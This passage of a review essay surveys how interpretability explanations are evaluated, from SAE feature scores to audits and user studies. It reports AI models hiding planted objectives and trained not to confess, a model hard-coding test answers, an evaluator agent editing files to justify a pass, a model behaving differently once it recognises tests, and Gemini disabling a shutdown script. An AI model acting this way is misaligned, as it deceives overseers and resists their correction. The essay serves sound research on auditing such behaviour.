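To pass, a measure had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. On real neurons with labels that were too broad, balanced accuracy fell that much for only 54%, while F1 and Pearson correlation did for more than 99%. For correlation, the share of neurons dropped to 60% when Oikarinen and colleagues used the common mixture of top and random passages. They got nearly the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories.

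They also checked whether each measure scores correct explanations higher than incorrect ones, using neurons whose function they already knew. A perfect result would be 1, and guessing would give about 0. Correlation reached 0.88 on representative data but 0.66 on top and random passages, and balanced accuracy reached 0.80. A researcher can therefore improve a test considerably by choosing a different formula or sample, without needing a better judge.

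Puri and colleagues also test precision, with a measure called clarity. A language model writes new passages from the description alone. If $P$ is the probability that a random new passage activates the feature more than a random passage of ordinary text, clarity is $|2P-1|$. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". The passages written from this description mostly failed to activate the feature, so its clarity was low. Its purity was high, because the strongest activations in natural text involved the word "belt".

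Descriptions of SAE features often had this problem. On Gemma 2 2B, clarity averaged 0.57 for SAE features and 0.67 for ordinary neurons, even though the SAE features had higher purity. Clarity compares machine-written passages with natural ones, so a feature that responds to the style of machine-written text could score well with almost any description. Running the test with shuffled descriptions would show how often this happens.

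### High scores without causal effects

An explanation can pass all these tests and still not describe what the model does with the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* showed this in 2023 for OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. The researchers took 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They first tested when the neurons were active, by collecting text that fitted each explanation and text that activated each neuron. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, for an average F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons got an F1 of 0, so the real ones carried information.

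Among these neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. This suggests that a very high simulation score was no better a sign of a high F1 than a fairly high one. The sample contained only high scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see, so the result doesn't show that simulation scores are worthless.

In the paper's example, a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. A neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five strongly activating passages and five random ones. If 1% of passages contain "2001", there is a 95% chance that none of the random ones do, and then the test can't detect the error.

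The researchers then tested causal effects by moving activations from one input to another. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers did this with groups of neurons, for tasks that included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals.

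On most tasks, neurons chosen for their high-scoring explanations of the relevant concept had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. The layers therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but choosing neurons by explanation score mostly missed them. No single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour on any task.

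SAE features seem to have clearer effects, though still modest ones. Puri and colleagues changed features by various amounts while a model wrote, and measured how often the described concept appeared. They call the result faithfulness:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

$R_0$ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share that any of the changes produced. If the share rises from 2% to 20%, faithfulness is 0.18. Average faithfulness was about 0.01 for neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 0.17 for SAE features. Some of the difference may come from the method, because Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's current activation but scaled SAE features by the highest activation they had seen. A feature whose role is to suppress a concept also scores 0 on this measure.

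*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives one reason why a feature's activity and its effects can differ. The paper identifies the words that each feature's direction makes more likely when projected directly onto the model's vocabulary. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are among these words. Its output score measures how much more probable the words become when the researchers turn the feature up. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few features scored high on both. Input scores were highest in the early layers, and output scores were highest in the late ones.

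For example, a feature that is active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near 0. When the researchers turned it up strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up moderately made the model write fluent sentences about hair. Someone looking for a way to make the model write about hair would have missed this feature if they had considered only features with high input scores.

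Choosing features by output score improved steering (deliberately shifting a model's output towards a concept). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this is partly because they compared their results with lower scores that other researchers had published. In their own runs on a standard benchmark, selection raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Their input score isn't an explanation score either, since a feature can have a good description of when it is active and still promote words other than those that activate it.

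### Leaving out the explanation

Researchers who want to judge a feature rather than its description can do without explanations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an intruder test. A person or language model sees five short passages and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A feature counts as interpretable if people can see what the other four passages have in common, even if they can't put it into words.

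On 56 SAE features from a small language model, people identified the intruder correctly 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human results, although the people were the two researchers themselves. Claude's intruder scores also correlated with fuzzing scores (0.74) and, less strongly, with detection scores (0.59).

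The test also shows whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. In one version, all five passages activate the feature, but one activates it at a different level from the others. If features simply switched on for a single concept, the level would make no difference and a model could find the intruder only by chance, 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating passage among four strongly activating ones 51% of the time. Many features therefore respond to something different, or at least vaguer, when they are weakly active.

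An intruder test can contain construction cues too. Paulo and Belrose mark the active tokens in the four real examples, then mark random tokens in the intruder, using the average number of marks in the real examples, rounded down. This removes most of the information that Chen's counting rule relies on. But a feature's active tokens are often next to each other, while random marks are usually scattered, so a judge might find the intruder from the pattern of marks. Testing an explanation-free rule that picks the passage with the most scattered marks would show how serious this problem is.

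In Paulo and Belrose's approach, a badly written description doesn't lower a feature's score. But the score can't show that the feature is important or that the model learned it. For example, the feature for the token "Stark" in a randomised network would be easy to recognise from four examples. A high intruder score also doesn't support any particular description, so a researcher who labels a feature "deception" still has to test that label.

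## Testing scores where the right answer is known

To show that an explanation is right, researchers need a model whose workings they already know. They can then count how often a method finds the true explanation and how often it produces a false one. Random baselines and shuffled explanations can't show that an explanation is right, though they can show that a score is flawed.

Few models have a known right answer because nobody can look up the true explanation of a naturally trained network. Korznikov and colleagues avoided the problem by generating artificial data from features they had chosen. To get known answers about actual networks, researchers have planted a behaviour in a language model, built small networks from known programs, or treated published analyses as correct.

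### A planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human judges.

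The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on machine-written documents that presented these flaws as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, as well as new flaws described in a prompt. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers then trained it not to admit the objective.

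The four teams knew none of this. They had different kinds of access:

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for flawed reward models | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviour, then a similar SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Clues in the model's answers and in the data, then keyword searches | 10 |
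| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Nothing: the team failed | More than 70 |

About one training document in 10,000 discussed the invented flaws. Teams 1 to 3 all found these documents, which allowed them to list the flaws. Team 3 never used the weights. Its first method, a search for "Carlos Mendoza", found one of the documents only because the machine-written text happened to keep reusing the same fictional names.

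Team 1's time of 1.5 hours is weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks, because Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team. One member in New York found the documents before most of the others, in California, had woken up, and the organisers then split the team so that the rest could carry on. The 1.5 hours is therefore the time of the fastest person in a group. The rest of the group also had SAEs and took three times as many hours as the team without them.

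The fastest auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected almost 200 of the features it activated before finding the right one. Marks and colleagues later tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar in meaning they are to a query. One of the incriminating documents came 20th. The search didn't use the audited model, so it can't have revealed anything hidden inside that model. The SAE feature may also have been responding only to text about badly behaved AI.

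SAEs did succeed in some cases where searching the training data failed. In an example from Anthropic's plain-language account, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe. A search for similar text finds only other recipes. Some of the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe relate to flawed reward models, and changing those features affects whether the chocolate appears. But the researchers knew the answer before running these tests, and Anthropic concluded that the work didn't settle whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

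The experiment can't give a dependable success rate either. All three teams examined the same model, and even if the teams had been independent, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Every team that had the weights also had the training data, so the result doesn't show whether SAEs can find an objective that no document describes.

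### Audits of many planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in each of 56 models, with four models per behaviour. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker method that only showed them good evasions or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was correct.

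The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered success by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

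SAEs did help in individual cases. The agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without them, although two tools that didn't look inside the model reached 15 of 16.

An accurate feature description can also fail to help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the right answer, but the investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. A tool's success therefore depends partly on the agent using it, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

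### Circuits built from programs

Researchers can describe a behaviour they planted in a network, but they don't know exactly how the network produces it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used networks in which the job of each component is also known. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small circuits with 163 labelled components. A compiler turned a short program into each network, and further training made the network's weights more natural while preserving the components' jobs. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the resulting network, one component detects each "x" and a later one combines the results into a fraction.

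The researchers also built an agent called HYVE to explain these circuits. It is told where the circuit is and given examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it inspects the activations, forms a hypothesis, and writes and runs code that intervenes on the component to test the hypothesis. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries another, up to a limit of three. Finally it assigns each component one of five roles, describes the component's job in words and states what the whole circuit does. The results depended on which language model ran the agent:

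| Language model | Correct role | Quality of description | Correct overall task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The figures for roles are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 43 attention components, which move information between tokens, and 120 MLP components, which process each token separately. The components in two of the five roles total exactly 43, and those in the other three total 120, which suggests that each role belongs to only one type of component. If so, guessing the most common role for each component's type would score 0.64, almost as much as Qwen.

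The descriptions are a harder test. Two AI judges rated each one as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and the lower rating counted. The best average was only slightly above 0.5.

An agent can often work out the overall task from the examples without studying the network. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could use any method. Both got about 77% of the tasks right, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. A correct answer about what a circuit does is therefore weak evidence that the agent understands how the circuit works.

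Even for individual components, an untested guess can score nearly as well as a tested explanation. When the researchers removed HYVE's testing stage, the quality score for Claude's descriptions fell from 0.58 to 0.51, and the score for GPT-5.4's fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. One reason is that the test code often failed. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only about half of its code ran.

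Khan and colleagues caution that their circuits, which average just two components, are smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many natural ones. So they also tried HYVE on ten components that the naturally trained model Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and the other two partly. Gemini, whose descriptions had scored highest on the benchmark, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. Gemini often treated a component as a cause because its activations correlated with the answer. The test covered only one circuit, and the researchers worked out the reference answers themselves, but it shows that a good result on the benchmark may not carry over to natural circuits.

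### Published findings as an answer key

Instead of using artificial circuits, researchers can test whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as published work on natural ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with six published circuit analyses. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of a circuit's components and designed experiments to find out what each one does. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions each answer matched. The agent came fairly close to the experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received one fixed batch of results and couldn't run its own experiments.

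Claude could already correctly describe at least one of the six circuits without being given any data. This circuit, the best known of the six, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about it, Claude listed individual components by number along with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

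Because of memorisation, a high score may reflect what the agent has read instead of how well it can interpret a network. An agent that relies on recall would do much worse on circuits nobody has written about, and those are the ones people would need it to interpret. Memorisation is also easy to miss. In its normal work, Claude didn't mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terminology and still made mistakes. Khan and colleagues left this circuit out of AgenticInterpBench because agents might remember it.

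To separate recall from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results before Claude saw them:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{real result} + \alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. It must therefore have been using the results, because α would not have affected its accuracy if it were only reciting what it remembered. Below that level, the noise made little difference. Claude may have been filling the gaps from memory, or it may have detected the real pattern despite the noise.

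Even without remembering a paper, Claude could sometimes guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone. A fair comparison should therefore include the score of a model given the task but no experimental results.

The answer key may also be wrong. One published analysis describes a component as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that accurately reported this mixed behaviour could lose marks for disagreeing with the published analysis.

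The scoring also compared only the final answers, so the agent got no credit for designing new prompts to test whether its hypotheses held more generally, something the simpler system couldn't do.

Haklay and colleagues propose a partial solution, a test that needs no answer key. If two attention components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so the test checks whether the components that an agent groups together are interchangeable. The score runs from −1 to 1. Random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five tasks tested, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test can distinguish sensible groups from random ones, but it does not assess the descriptions, so an agent could group the right components and still be wrong about what they do.

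### Rerunning the research

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent because an AI agent's final answer doesn't show how the agent reached it. The system reads an interpretability project's report, runs the code, and checks whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold on new data or models. They tested it on 30 projects: ten in which AI agents replicated known findings, ten in which agents investigated open questions, and ten code repositories written by people.

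In one replication of the famous circuit, the agent reported that the evidence strongly supported the published account, although in its own test the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. An evaluation that compared only the conclusions would have given the report full marks. In another project, the reported correlation of 0.66 was calculated on only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. On the full data it was 0.72.

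MechEvalAgent agreed with human evaluators on more than 80% of its checks, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. It found 67 of the 87 problems that people found, and 51 more that they hadn't reported.

The system flagged 51 extra problems partly because it evaluated each project three times and a failure in any run counted, whereas only one person reviewed each project. Some also reflected differences of interpretation, such as whether repeated code is redundant. The human reviewers, who had helped write the paper, found 20 problems that the system missed. In early runs, the system sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to justify a pass, so the researchers blocked it from doing so.

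Rerunning the work can expose an unsupported claim, but it can't show that an explanation is true, because a badly designed experiment can also give the same result each time.

### From known answers to unknown ones

A method's success on a planted behaviour, a purpose-built circuit or a famous published circuit is evidence about how it will perform on other models only if those models are similar to the test case in the ways the method depends on. If planted objectives are easier to find than natural ones, an auditor who relies on the success rate for planted objectives will be too reassured when an audit finds nothing.

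Which respects matter depends on the method. Semantic search works only if a document discusses the objective, and an agent that relies on memory can succeed only if the answer has been published. Other methods may work only because the planted behaviour leaves traces in activations on unrelated text.

Researchers can test this by planting the same behaviour with different methods and seeing whether the results change. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed a given quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

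Accuracy varied widely with how the model was trained. It was usually among the lowest when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's ordinary training data instead of adding it afterwards, although the first approach is probably closer to how natural quirks arise. Accuracy also fell, from an average of 41.1% to 16.3%, when a second model learned the quirk from the first model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on models made in several ways, with the quirk equally strong in each. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

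Researchers can also measure what else the planting changed. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compare each altered model with the original on general knowledge, conversation, how natural its written reasoning looks, and whether its activations on unrelated text reveal the planted behaviour. They tested the logit lens, a tool that translates activations directly into likely next words, on 19 of the models with harmless quirks. It tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Careless planting can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better.

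To limit the damage, they blend the altered model's weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

A smaller $q$ preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour. A model that passes all these checks may still differ from a natural case in a way nobody has measured.

The most direct check is to try the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to mostly real user prompts and investigated its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

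An AI predictor then had to judge whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that translates activations into text had all been useful in audits of planted behaviour. In this task, none of them made the predictor more accurate than it was when it read only the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk is easier to find because it often appears in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. A tool may detect both the parameter names and the wrong range without showing that one led to the other. The text translations included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

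This is a bad sign for using these tools on natural behaviour, but the comparison isn't exact. The task in the audits was to find what unusual thing a model does, whereas the task in this test was to predict what a particular edit would do, and the predictor could read the whole conversation. Some of the tools' advantage may have disappeared because the question changed. A cleaner test would use the same question for planted and natural behaviours in the same model, and measure how much each tool adds in both cases.

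## Testing whether an explanation helps its reader

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues judged their tools by whether an AI predictor did better with them than without them. The same test works for any explanation, whether the reader is a person or an AI agent. If an explanation contains something true and relevant about a model, readers who have it should do better at a task that depends on understanding the model. An explanation that passes this test has predictive validity. Researchers can run the test without knowing how the model works, because they only measure how well the readers do.

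### Measuring the benefit

Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as

$$U = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

where "correct" means that a person correctly predicts what the model does on a new input. A negative value means that the explanation made people worse. Debugging utility has the same form, with the chance of fixing a model's error in place of the chance of a correct prediction.

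People may also do better because they got any explanation at all, perhaps because it made them look at the case for longer. A third group that gets an irrelevant explanation can reveal this. Suppose 300 people each predict whether a model will approve one loan application. Of the 100 with no explanation, 60 are right. Of the 100 with the model's explanation, 72 are right, so the utility is 0.12. The last 100 get an equally long explanation of a different lender's model, and 68 are right. Only 0.04 of the 0.12 then seems to come from what the explanation contains.

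The group with no explanation is still necessary. If the irrelevant explanation had misled people and only 50 of those who saw it had been right, the real explanation would have beaten it by 0.22, despite beating no explanation by only 0.12.

Such studies also have to be large. With 100 people per group, even the difference of 0.12 could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 68% and 72%, researchers would need about 2,050 independent predictions in each group. This is one reason user studies are much rarer than automated scores.

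The choice of task matters too, because people who can reason about an explanation can't necessarily use it to achieve a further goal. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) distinguishes reasoning about the explanation itself, such as working out which change to the input would alter the output, from further goals, such as noticing when a system is about to make a mistake.

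### Estimating apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps its reader. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, registering their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a model that added up amounts for each apartment's features, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

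Some participants had a model that used two properties of an apartment, and others had one that used eight. Half of the participants could see the amount the model attached to each property, while the rest saw only which properties it used and what it predicted. With one exception, every group got the same prediction for the same apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

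In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the amounts in the two-property model guessed its predictions most accurately, so that version was the most interpretable by the standard of simulatability.

This didn't lead them to use the model better. On ten ordinary apartments, their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the hidden eight-property model. On average the model was more accurate than they were, so following it more closely would have helped. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one.

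Seeing how much the model added for each feature also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see the $350,000 per bathroom could have used it to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't see it. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

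In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model and could then revise their estimates. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The simple, visible model again had no significant advantage over the complex, hidden one. But this time, people who could see the amounts were no worse at correcting the mistakes.

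Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the amounts had distracted people from the odd layout, which they were more likely to notice if they had to form their own opinion first. In the fourth experiment, they warned half the participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible amounts again made people worse at correcting the prediction if they hadn't been warned. Among those who had, the gap vanished for one apartment and was no longer significant for a more extreme one. This fits the idea of information overload. But the warning also asked people to take the odd layout into account, and that instruction might have outweighed any effect of the display, whatever caused it.

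The participants were members of the public using one very simple model, and experts might behave differently. The effect of simplicity also depends on the task. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people had to recognise the more accurate of two models. The study found no evidence that the number of features made a difference, although the simplest of the explanation methods it compared worked best.

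The format of an explanation can change what people do. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented the same model in two ways, as a set of rules joined by "or" and as a points system. For example, "approve if A and B, or A and C, or B and C" is equivalent to giving one point each for A, B and C and approving at two points. People relied more on the points system but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the points look more complicated by using numbers that weren't whole, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Both formats describe the model exactly, so a measure of faithfulness would give them the same score even though people made different decisions with them.

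### Being helped and feeling helped

People's answers about whether an explanation helped them can be misleading, though asking them would be much easier than running a test. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model than in the complex, hidden one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, yet they followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence wasn't significant.

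Automated metrics may not capture how people feel about explanations either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations of what would have changed a model's answer, such as "the model would have called this mushroom edible if it had no smell". Researchers usually evaluate these with formulas. Some count the changed properties, and others measure how realistic the altered case is or whether the changed properties are important to the model's answer.

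The study compared seven such metrics with ratings from 167 people, who judged 85 explanations of models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They rated whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's answer seemed accurate. Only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating across all 85 explanations. It measures how much closer the altered case is to examples of its new class than to examples of other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The correlations for the other six metrics were between -0.1 and 0.1.

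The correlations also differed between datasets. Several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms, the correlations for obesity were mostly positive, and none were significant for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues also tried all 127 possible combinations of metrics, but on average each type of statistical model they used predicted the ratings less well than guessing the average rating would have. In one example the best combination explained 33% of the variation, but it was picked from 127 attempts on only 25 explanations, so luck probably contributed.

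With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Its results are good evidence that none of the metrics can replace people's ratings, but they can't rule out weaker correlations within a dataset.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that metrics should be grounded more directly in human perception, but this could be worse for safety. Participants rated the explanations without using them for a task, so the ratings mostly measure plausibility. A metric that matched the ratings perfectly would also give high scores to convincing but false explanations. To find out whether any of the seven metrics predicts that an explanation will help its reader, researchers would have to give readers a task and compare their performance with the metrics' scores.

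### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect when a user is asking a model for something harmful. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B. Linear probes used all the raw activations, while SAE probes used only one or a few SAE features.

The main test used 3,850 prompts that differed from the training data. Some of the harmful prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful because they quoted a dangerous request, but they only asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

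The linear probe was almost perfect on these prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. The researchers had expected SAE probes to do better, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Probes with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, and they did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

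The SAEs caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of the loss.

The explanation scores weren't a good guide to usefulness either. In some versions, the researchers reset a share of the SAE's features before training it further. These SAEs made better probes than the originals but seemed to get lower explanation scores. Smith and colleagues treat this result cautiously, partly because the reset features had less time to train.

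SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers then removed such differences from the data, which presumably improved the linear probes too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could reveal similar flaws. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports more generally that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

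Google DeepMind's team made research on SAEs a lower priority after these and other negative results. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. It still expected SAEs to be good for exploring unexplained behaviour.

That is a good argument about where to direct effort, but it doesn't show that the features are wrong. The utility formula compares having an explanation with having none, whereas this test compared SAEs with the best available alternative. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could perform worse than the alternative. The linear probe performed better but explained nothing, since people can use it to detect harmful requests without understanding how Gemma represents them.

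### Measuring progress by proxy tasks

In December 2025 the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. It felt that it had learned little, because it couldn't tell what a given reconstruction error meant for any practical purpose. The post recommends starting from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then choosing a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models. Success at the task should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the goal.

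The post's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't provide a better one. The post presents this as proof that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough to be useful.

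The post also points out that changing activations can have side effects, so researchers need to check that the behaviour changed because the model was less aware of the test. They could do this by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size, which would serve the same purpose as the irrelevant explanation in a user study.

The post warns that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks, since they are also measures, and that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy will fit its quirks instead of solving the real problem. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every lie the model doesn't announce. The post advises researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different kinds of data, and to change the proxy when it no longer tracks the goal.

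These precautions are sensible, but they work best against failures that someone has already imagined. To discover the lie detector's problem, researchers need examples of models lying without saying so. If they had many such examples, they could have included them in the benchmark from the start.

### Moving a metric and understanding a model

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that this approach conflates learning how a model works with improving a chosen result, such as the rate of deception. A method can do either without the other. Yogesh worries that in practice only the second will count as success, because research on a model's internals takes extra effort but has to compete on results with methods that skip this work. Research that wins this comparison will survive, whether or not it taught anyone anything about the model.

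The Sonnet audit partly supports this criticism, since the post describes the main result as an application rather than a gain in understanding. But the post also argues that proxy tasks can test understanding directly. Blind audits for hidden objectives do this, as does any prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

In an example from the team's own work, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test environment and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. If so, a clearer prompt should stop this behaviour. When they told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

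This is a reasonable answer to Yogesh, as long as researchers choose tasks of this kind. The successful prediction shows that the team understood something about why the model resisted shutdown. However, the prediction was about the model's behaviour and reveals little about its internal computation, which the researchers never examined.

Others object that the approach favours quick results over deep discoveries. One critic commented on the post that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have done so. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and thinks some researchers should pursue it, but that too many already do. It recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about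 two weeks, and then looking for a task that can confirm the findings.

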